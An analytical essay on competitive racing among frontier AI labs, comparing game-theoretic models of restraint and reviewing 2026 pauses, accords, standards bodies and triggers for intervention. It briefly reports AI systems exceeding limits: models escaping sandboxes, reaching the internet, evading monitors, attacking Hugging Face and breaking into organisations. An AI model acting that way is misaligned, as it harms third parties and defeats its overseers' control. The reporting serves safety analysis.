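In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so the example is in the middle range. If the labs start tied on the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.4 and joint racing is worth 0.3448.

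Now suppose the leader is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too and gets 0.3396 in total. This is less than it gets by racing at once, because briefly avoiding some risk is worth less than the lead it gave up. If the rival instead paces after catching up, the formula in the paper's appendix gives the leader 0.370, which is better than racing. The leader gives up the same lead in both cases, so whether pacing is better than racing depends entirely on what the rival does after catching up.

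The same formula works for other leads. Slowing down is the better choice only if the leader is confident enough that its rival will pace, and the formula also gives that threshold.

| Rival's distance behind | Leader's payoff if the rival then paces | Leader's payoff if the rival keeps racing | Chance of pacing the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
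| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.335 | Slowing at once never pays |

The distances are in the model's own units and do not correspond to months. In the middle range, a leader with a short lead risks little by slowing down and needs only slight confidence that its rival will pace, while a leader with a long lead needs a great deal of confidence. Beyond a distance of about 0.29, the leader would rather race even if it were certain that the rival would pace.

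A silent slowdown is therefore a gamble in this range. Both firms already prefer joint pacing to joint racing, so the leader only needs to change what its rival expects and have good reason to believe the rival's answer. It gives up less by proposing joint restraint before it slows down than by slowing down and hoping the rival follows.

Joint pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it is level, and both firms pace only after that. The follower has good reason not to slow down earlier, because the further behind it is, the less willing the leader is to wait.

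An offer can also come too late. If the frontier is far above the threshold, the firms must give up a lot of growth and bear the risk for a long time before safety catches up. In the example, two firms at the same level prefer to wait only if the frontier is less than about 0.65 above the threshold. Beyond that, they keep racing even though the danger is greater.

A leader might also be able to lower both cutoffs by speeding up safety progress, because racing then offers less extra growth over pacing. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the second cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8, and a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, but a lab that gave its safety methods to everyone would be trying to raise g. The effect is weaker when the hazard grows with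 distance from the threshold, because faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold. If the hazard grows in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

The numbers in that example are not forecasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem in months and percentages. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts with the first AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. Each lab spends another 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

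Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower lab has more of it at each level of capability. Every lab's research adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three labs. Labs that finish sooner have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's total value at the end of the period.

A lab that finishes a month sooner gets its money earlier, which is worth 0.25 percent of its payoff, and improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5 percent. Suppose a month's delay by all three labs would lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by V percentage points. A single lab's delay would lower it by only V/3. The lab will accept the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75, so V must be at least 8.25. If a common rule delays all three labs, their odds of winning don't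 change and the hazard falls by the full V points, so the delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25.

In the model, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months, and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all instead spend the share that is best for them as a group, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. That share is only 0.06 percent of computing power, but research continues because computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 2,900-fold over the period. If a rule setting a common share may delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

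Gan attributes the difference between racing and the common rule to the *contest* for the prize and the *hazard externality*, which is each lab's tendency to ignore the part of its added risk that falls on the others. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, about 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule brings. But removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

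In the model, both causes would disappear if every lab immediately published its capability findings. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance them all together, so every lab would consider the full hazard. Gan calls this an ideal. Real labs publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals that would also read the findings.

The results for a single lab acting alone are much less encouraging. In each row of the table, one lab commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best response. When all three race, each has a research share of 50 percent.

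| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Risk when one lab holds back | Risk when all three do | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction comes from the change in the restrained lab's own research. In the first row, if its rivals had continued at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent. Only the last few points come from the rivals, which slow down somewhat because each now has one serious competitor instead of two.

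Even that small response is uncertain. Rivals may react to a slight slowdown by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, they slow down if the ratio is above 3 and speed up if it is below 3. Gan assumes a ratio of exactly 3, at which small changes in one lab's speed have no effect on the others. A leader that slows down to set an example should not count on rivals following.

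One can also calculate from the model's payoff formula how restraint affects each lab. Slowing to 10 percent lowers the restrained lab's expected payoff by only 1 or 2 percent, slowing to 5 percent lowers it by about 4 percent, and slowing to 0.06 percent lowers it by about a fifth. Each rival's expected payoff rises by about 40 percent in the mildest case and more than doubles in the most extreme case, because the rival is safer and more likely to win the prize. This is what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, except that the three labs started out equal.

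Mild restraint, cutting research from 50 to 10 percent, delays the lab's finish by only about ten months, because growing computing power makes up for much of the cut. By Olson's condition the lab should still refuse, since it loses slightly, but it would accept if it cared even a little about the rest of society. If all three labs adopted the 0.06 percent share, each would expect more than three times its payoff from racing. In the model, however, such a pledge would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

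### Assumptions behind the 18 and 69 months

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example supplied the number of labs and a 40 percent risk if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan used the 40 percent to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, and assumed the 50 percent research share, the size of the prize and the discount rate. Only the results under other conditions, such as the 69 months, are outputs of the model.

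The importance of the contest is also partly assumed. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly 50 percent on capability research. At that share V is about 8.25. Discounting and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 of that 8.25, so the contest has to explain the rest. In the fitted model, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The 55 percent figure is not absurd, but nobody has measured it.

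The conclusions change if the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the labs have much less to gain from agreeing. The contest then accounts for an average of 44 percent of the improvement, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent. Labs would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize, because a month's delay would prevent so little harm, and no strength of contest could produce the assumed 50 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which are below this limit. However, those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and ones that did would probably be higher.

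The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, which is when a leader would have the least time to organise anyone. The danger is then concentrated in so few months that a lab can avoid much of it by moving through them quickly. If its rivals devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, a lab would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value instead of refitting it, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff devote 95 percent of their computing power to capability research, the most the model allows. For a 36-month takeoff, the results are similar to the main case, and a common rule extends the period to 84 months.

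### Large leads and small leads

In both models, joint restraint can be worth much more to labs than restraint by one lab alone. Their results differ on what a single lab can do, mainly because they are based on different assumptions.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Two | Three in the main case |
| What creates the danger | The more capable firm's distance ahead of safety | Every lab's research |
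| Can firms respond to each other? | Yes, immediately | No, each keeps one research share throughout |
| Losses that firms count | The end of their own profits | The end of their own profits |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down controls all of the danger, but only until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, the leader removes at most its own third of the danger, but does so for the whole period. Which model is more realistic depends on the kind of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's fits better if the main worry is an AI model more capable than any before it. Gan's fits better for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because any lab with sufficiently capable AI models can have one.

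The difference in timing explains why the models give different results for voluntary pledges. In Gan's model, labs choose their speeds once and so cannot punish a rival that breaks its word, which means a pledge fails almost by assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see and answer every change immediately. The two assumptions are equally unrealistic, since real labs can respond, but only after a delay. Their pledges should therefore be more durable than in Gan's model but less durable than in Fudenberg and Koh's.

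The effect of better safety research also differs between models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes pacing easier to sustain. Gan finds that racing labs respond to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Sharing safety methods also lowers the risk in Gan's model, but it does not slow any lab down. For the same reason, Gan concludes that a voluntary accord on safety audits would not slow the race.

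Both models leave out harm to people outside the labs, so their cutoffs show when restraint is profitable for the labs themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they took social losses into account. A leader that also weighs harm to outsiders should be willing to slow down at a lower level of danger. Where restraint is not profitable for any lab, only a government can be expected to impose it.

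Whether a large lead is a reason to keep racing or to slow down depends on how dangerous racing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, it is a reason to keep racing, because the leader has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. Above the second cutoff, it is a reason to slow down. If the effective hazard in their example were 1.2 instead of 0.9, racing would be worth 0.3125 to the leader. Slowing down against a rival that never stops racing would be worth 0.322 with a lead of 0.1 and 0.332 with a lead of 0.5, because the larger lead gives the leader more time without risk.

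The labs in Gan's model start level, but the contest formula suggests that a very large lead would weaken a lab's motive to hurry. Gaining a month raises the payoff of a lab level with its rivals by 2.5 percent, by improving its odds of winning the prize. The same gain adds about 2.1 percent for a lab already one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and about 1.3 percent for a lab two years ahead. The effect shrinks because there is a single prize, and a lab that will probably win it has less to gain from going faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every increase in the lead raises profits, however large the lead already is. A leader far ahead would therefore have to know whether its market has one prize or an endless series of them.

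The models' results differ less when the lead is small. In Gan's contest, a lab three weeks ahead of two level rivals has about a 34.5 percent chance of winning the prize, and giving up its lead lowers that chance by little more than one percentage point. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a leader with a small lead needs only slight confidence in its rival to justify slowing down. Leads in 2026 have been about this short. A leader in that position can offer restraint first without losing much, but it should make any longer restraint conditional on its rivals joining.

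## What can a leader do, and what happened when leaders acted?

The leader in these models can change only its own speed. A real leader has other options, which vary widely in how much they intrude on other companies. It can slow down or withhold its own models, share safety methods and incident reports, or give defenders early access to a dangerous capability. It can attach conditions to what it sells, make commitments jointly with other labs, or ask a government to impose rules on everyone. The most intrusive option is coercion. AI labs tried nearly all of the milder measures in 2026.

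### Slowing down or withholding a model

When a lab slows down, its rivals have less reason to fear coming second, so they may feel able to slow down too. They also get a chance to take its customers, and the slowdown fails if they do that without slowing down themselves. The lab cannot recover the time it loses during a pause, but it can easily end the pause, so rivals have little reason to treat it as a lasting promise.

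OpenAI stopped part of its training twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. Meanwhile, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

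Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He said this while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

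| Step in 2026 | Reason | Did a rival slow down in response? | Did a rival gain ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | No clear case | Too short to tell |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and riskier training, August | Its models had broken into three organisations | No clear case | No lasting loss; it led one major index in November |
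| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A model had reached the internet | No clear case | Too short to tell |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model exceeded its limits in tests | No clear case | Possibly, for a few weeks |
| Meta delays Muse | Safety and security concerns | No clear case | No lasting loss visible |

Anthropic's halt came at about the same time as OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic had three break-ins to deal with and would have had reason to stop anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that one lab followed the other.

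The training pauses were also too short to show whether rivals gained. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points and two weeks is about 0.5. Even at twice that rate, neither pause would have set OpenAI back by much more than a point, about the smallest difference the index can detect. The shelved release left a longer gap, because OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not come out until 17 November. Before then, new models from Google and then Anthropic took the lead on one index. Both companies would probably have released them anyway, and OpenAI had nearly caught up by late November.

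The condition for ending a pause can show whether a lab is fixing its own fault or trying to stabilise competition. OpenAI resumed when it had repaired its defences, and nothing its rivals did could have changed the length of the pause. A pause meant to stabilise competition would depend on what other labs did, for instance by lasting only as long as they paused too. By this test, all five steps were repairs or ordinary product decisions. They were sensible, but they are poor evidence of how rivals would respond to a pause offered as part of a bargain.

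The closest thing to such an offer came on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the appeal would otherwise look like an attempt to capture the regulators. Altman accepted that pacing would slow progress but thought it well worth doing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. However, Anthropic and OpenAI made a firm promise only to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which does not limit how fast any company moves.

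### Sharing safety methods and incident reports

Sharing a safety method makes it easier for followers to be careful. They don't have to give anything up, so they have little reason to refuse, and the leader keeps most of its lead unless the method also makes models more capable. Some followers may still ignore the method, and others may use the added safety as a reason to go faster, as racing labs do in Gan's model. The leader cannot take back a published method, which matters most when the publication describes a weakness that attackers could use.

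OpenAI's September pause produced some information of this kind. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company moved its research models into an offline environment and then had its strongest models try to break out. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software computers meant to be sealed off from the machine they run on), found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

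Some of the flaws were in open-source software that many other companies use. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool built into popular web software. Its developers had fixed the error in the source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem. A rival lab that ran the same software therefore became safer without needing to trust OpenAI or agree to anything. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

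This account comes largely from OpenAI. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and they said in October that they had not verified the company's repairs. It is unclear whether any other lab changed its training environment after reading the report.

A lab that reports an accident gives its competitors something to use against it, and it could learn from other labs' reports without publishing its own. Voluntary reports therefore tend to be scarcest where they would be most useful. A leader can reduce the disadvantage of reporting by going first, but a rule requiring all labs to report the same kinds of incident would be a more lasting remedy.

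### Giving defenders a head start

A leader that has built a dangerous capability can let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The first partners were a small group that included large technology companies and banks, and Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June, according to Fortune (2026).

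This use of a lead is unusual because the benefit can outlast the lead. A repaired flaw stays repaired after a rival catches up. The leader can withdraw access from a partner that misuses the model, but the partner keeps what it has already learned.

The length of the lead still matters, because it limits how long defenders have to repair flaws. If defenders repaired 30 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 78 percent would still be open after three weeks, which was Anthropic's lead on Epoch's index in June. Only 20 percent would still be open after four and a half months, which was the lead that Anthropic and OpenAI together had over the next lab. A head start therefore helps defenders much more if the other leading labs also restrict their equivalent models. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Cyber in November, though it may have decided to independently.

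The choice of partners is another weakness. Large technology companies and banks already have strong security teams, while a small hospital or a volunteer software project may get no access. Early access is also valuable, so a lab might favour important customers. In an August open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others appealed to governments and technology companies to act at once (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). This suggests they did not think private partnerships were enough.

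Some security flaws take longer to repair than any lab's lead lasts. In December Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of Claude had found flaws in some methods of encryption. At about the same time, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined two US security agencies in urging organisations to replace older encryption as soon as possible. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026) notes that the joint appeal may not relate to Anthropic's findings. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic's method could in theory also solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the newer standards. A leader that discovers such a weakness early needs other companies and a government to act on it, because it cannot replace the world's encryption by itself.

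Strengthening other companies' defences can also affect how labs race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a promise to pace lasts only if the effective hazard exceeds 0.5. If better defences lowered the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, racing would be less dangerous, but no such promise would last. The result could be worse than joint pacing, though better than racing with poor defences. The labs were not pacing in 2026, so Project Glasswing could not have disrupted such an arrangement.

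### Conditions on access to models and compute

A company that sells something its rivals need can demand safety tests as a condition of sale, or refuse to sell at all. Careless conduct then has consequences immediately, instead of only after an accident. But the threat works only on a customer with no alternative supplier. With several labs offering models of similar quality in late 2026, a company that lost access to one could usually switch to another. Chips and data centres are harder to replace. A supplier can restore access quickly, but a customer that has found another supplier or built its own system may not return, and the supplier then loses its influence over it.

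OpenAI's decision on Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a refusal. SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab formerly called xAI, had bought Cursor, making an OpenAI customer part of a competitor. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

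Two features of the decision suggest that OpenAI's motive was commercial. First, the decision followed a change in Cursor's ownership, and Cursor could not regain access by improving its safety practices. Second, OpenAI planned to keep serving Cursor for another eleven weeks, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought Cursor was dangerous. OpenAI may also have had a security reason, since a rival lab could study a model's answers to improve its own model. However, protecting its lead in this way would still benefit OpenAI commercially, and it would stabilise the field only if OpenAI then used the lead to make development safer. The case closely resembles Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf a year earlier.

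A supplier that refused access in order to improve safety would publish its standard in advance, apply it to its friends as well as its competitors, and restore access when the customer met it. Neither the Cursor nor the Windsurf decision fits that description.

Gan's model gives a further reason to be careful with this measure. With two racing labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent, because each lab has one fewer rival to beat and bears half of the hazard instead of a third. That is lower than the 57 percent that results when one of the three labs almost stops its research. A leader could therefore claim that driving a competitor out of business is a safety measure, and within the model it would be right. But the model has no prices, and it assumes that the missing lab's chips disappear with it, whereas in reality they would probably go to a remaining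 lab.

### Joint commitments

In the middle range of danger, where each lab would limit its speed if the others did, a joint commitment can change what labs expect of one another, but only if it covers speed and the labs believe it. It fails if members cheat or if a strong follower doesn't join. Members can usually leave a voluntary commitment at any time, though leaving publicly may embarrass them.

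The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest joint commitment so far. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* set out its terms. Each company is to have

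- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for example for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The agreement includes no penalties. The Center for AI Safety found that the four commitments go little further than what the labs had already promised. It considered the meetings potentially more important, because they might give competitors a way to discuss safety without breaching competition law.

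Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it doesn't limit how much computing power labs use for capability research. Gaining a month still improves a lab's odds of winning the prize as much as before. Audits might make labs do more safety research, so Gan also calculates what happens if every lab has to devote a larger share of its computing power to it.

| Share spent on safety research | Share that racing labs spend on capability research | Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
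|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research lowers the risk in every row. It also usually reduces the harm that a month's delay prevents, so the labs speed up. In the last row, they spend everything else on capability research and serve no customers, which is unrealistic. Even with that much safety research, the risk is far higher than it would be under a common rule on speed with safety research at the original 5 percent.

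Gan's argument is limited because the model does not represent audits themselves, so it cannot be used to assess whether an auditor would catch a lab about to run a dangerous test. An audit that stopped one disastrous experiment would be valuable even if every lab kept racing. The accord would also go beyond its written commitments if the regular meetings led to an agreement on speed.

The companies have moved slowly. They set their first dates on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held the board review. In early December it was too soon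 to say whether the accord had changed any lab's conduct, but outsiders could now check the companies' progress against these dates.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed creating their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 24 September, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it was modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

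The labs had first wanted a body with federal backing. A draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules, and the White House told the three labs to agree among themselves first. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide how labs should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not settled whether the body should run tests itself or leave them to the US government's testing centre.

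Like the accord, these plans contain no limit on speed, so Gan's argument applies to them too. Membership is also a problem, because Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although the body might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to those developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by the same three labs and Microsoft, said that companies sometimes create a new organisation instead of solving the problem.

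Business Today reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, thought the three labs could work together on safety without the government waiver that Anthropic had proposed. There was still no public sign of a launch on 4 December, so legal uncertainty does not seem to be what held the labs back.

That day, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace for another set of commitments, the Dumfries House Principles. Under these principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), those who develop and deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm in proportion. The principles are not meant to shape regulation. They may encourage a shared view of good conduct, but they don't reassure a lab that fears being overtaken.

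### Asking government to bind everyone

A law can remove the main objection to restraint, because a lab that obeys it does not fall behind rivals bound by the same law. However, the leader loses control over the outcome. Legislators may refuse, weaken the proposal, or write a rule that suits the largest companies. A law is also harder to undo than a pledge, which makes it more credible to rivals but more harmful if it is badly designed.

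American labs did ask for government involvement. Fortune reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed Trump's June order, which created a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Amodei's September essay asked for much more, including limits on unchecked progress. He ranked possible agreements with rival governments from easiest to hardest: bans on a few plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons, testing before release, a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors, and a general slowdown. He argued that each side would give up relatively little if a speed limit slowed progress from "extremely fast" to only somewhat fast.

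The White House then chose the voluntary accord. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, instead released recommendations on 18 November under which the state would set binding standards, require independent testing during training and before release, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also gain the power to cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. That cap would directly limit the speed of AI development, which neither the accord nor the planned standards body does. California has not yet made the recommendations law.

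The November elections improved the prospects for a federal AI law, but passing one would still require Republican votes. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a vote, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to agree on narrower measures, such as protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft and enforcing limits on chip exports to China. Large majorities might also support compulsory incident reports. Such rules would protect the American lead and make a later agreement on the pace of AI development easier to check, but they would not slow development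 themselves.

An American law would also leave Chinese labs free to continue. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, because otherwise unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. That lead has averaged about seven months, so a law could create several times as much delay as any single lab could, but still less than a year. A longer delay would require an agreement with China.

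### Coercion

Coercion means threatening a rival with harm unless it stops. The best-known proposal of this kind is about states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to gain sole control of AI far more capable than humans should expect other states to sabotage the project. If every state expected this, none would try. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

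Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, this arrangement requires a state to strike before its rival succeeds, so the state has to judge how close the rival is. In RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether states could make that judgement reliably and whether sabotage would work without provoking a wider conflict. Jason Ross Arnold likewise warned in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. An attack would also damage trust between the states, which would take longer to restore than a data centre.

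Even if the proposal worked for states, it would not work for companies. States rely on threats because no authority above them reliably enforces agreements, whereas AI labs operate under governments and courts. A lab that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime, and doing deliberately what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face by accident. Threatening sabotage openly enough to deter anyone would invite prosecution. A lab that believes a rival is about to cause a disaster can lawfully warn the public, refuse to supply the rival, go to court, or tell the government what it knows.

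## What events have been proposed as triggers for acting?

A *trigger* is an observable condition, stated in advance, that starts an intervention. If a lab publishes its trigger, rivals can plan around it and critics can notice if the lab fails to act. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer of 2026 after something had already gone wrong, and outsiders could not have known beforehand what would make them stop.

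Labs and their executives have proposed triggers based on a rival's progress, the leader's lead, rivals' safeguards, a model's dangerous abilities, an incident, and the pace of automated AI research. Judging a trigger requires knowing who measures the condition, whether a lab can game it, whether it comes early enough, and what ends the intervention.

### A rival close to success

The oldest of these triggers is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Success here means building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

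Two years may not be ample warning. If the rival is equally likely to succeed in any month, a 50 percent chance over two years implies a 16 percent chance within the first six months, when the companies might still be negotiating. OpenAI would also have to estimate a competitor's chances without seeing its unreleased work. It could avoid its promise by deciding that the rival was not safety-conscious, which is easy to believe of a competitor. The Charter also doesn't explain how the assistance would end.

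OpenAI would step aside only if another project were ahead, so this rule applies to a follower. A leader with the same aim would have to offer terms on which a follower could join it.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published in April, leaves it out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he gives no probability and doesn't promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact. Altman also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not explain in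 the new list what happened to the clause.

### The leader's own lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, acknowledges that the earlier commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

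People disagreed about how much this changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took significant responsibility for the rewrite, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically reserved the right to do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. A critic replied in the comments that if the policy was conditional on others, it could have been written that way from the start, and that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change.

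The critic has the better argument about what rivals could expect, because a promise that already contains the exception is a stronger signal that the lab might not pause than a right to revise the promise. But the old promise may not have been credible, because a lab that believed pausing would only let a careless competitor take the lead would probably have used its right to revise.

Anthropic's current commitments about competitors concern *highly capable* models, a category meant to match the policy's threshold for automated research. The table lists what Anthropic has promised in four situations.

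| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
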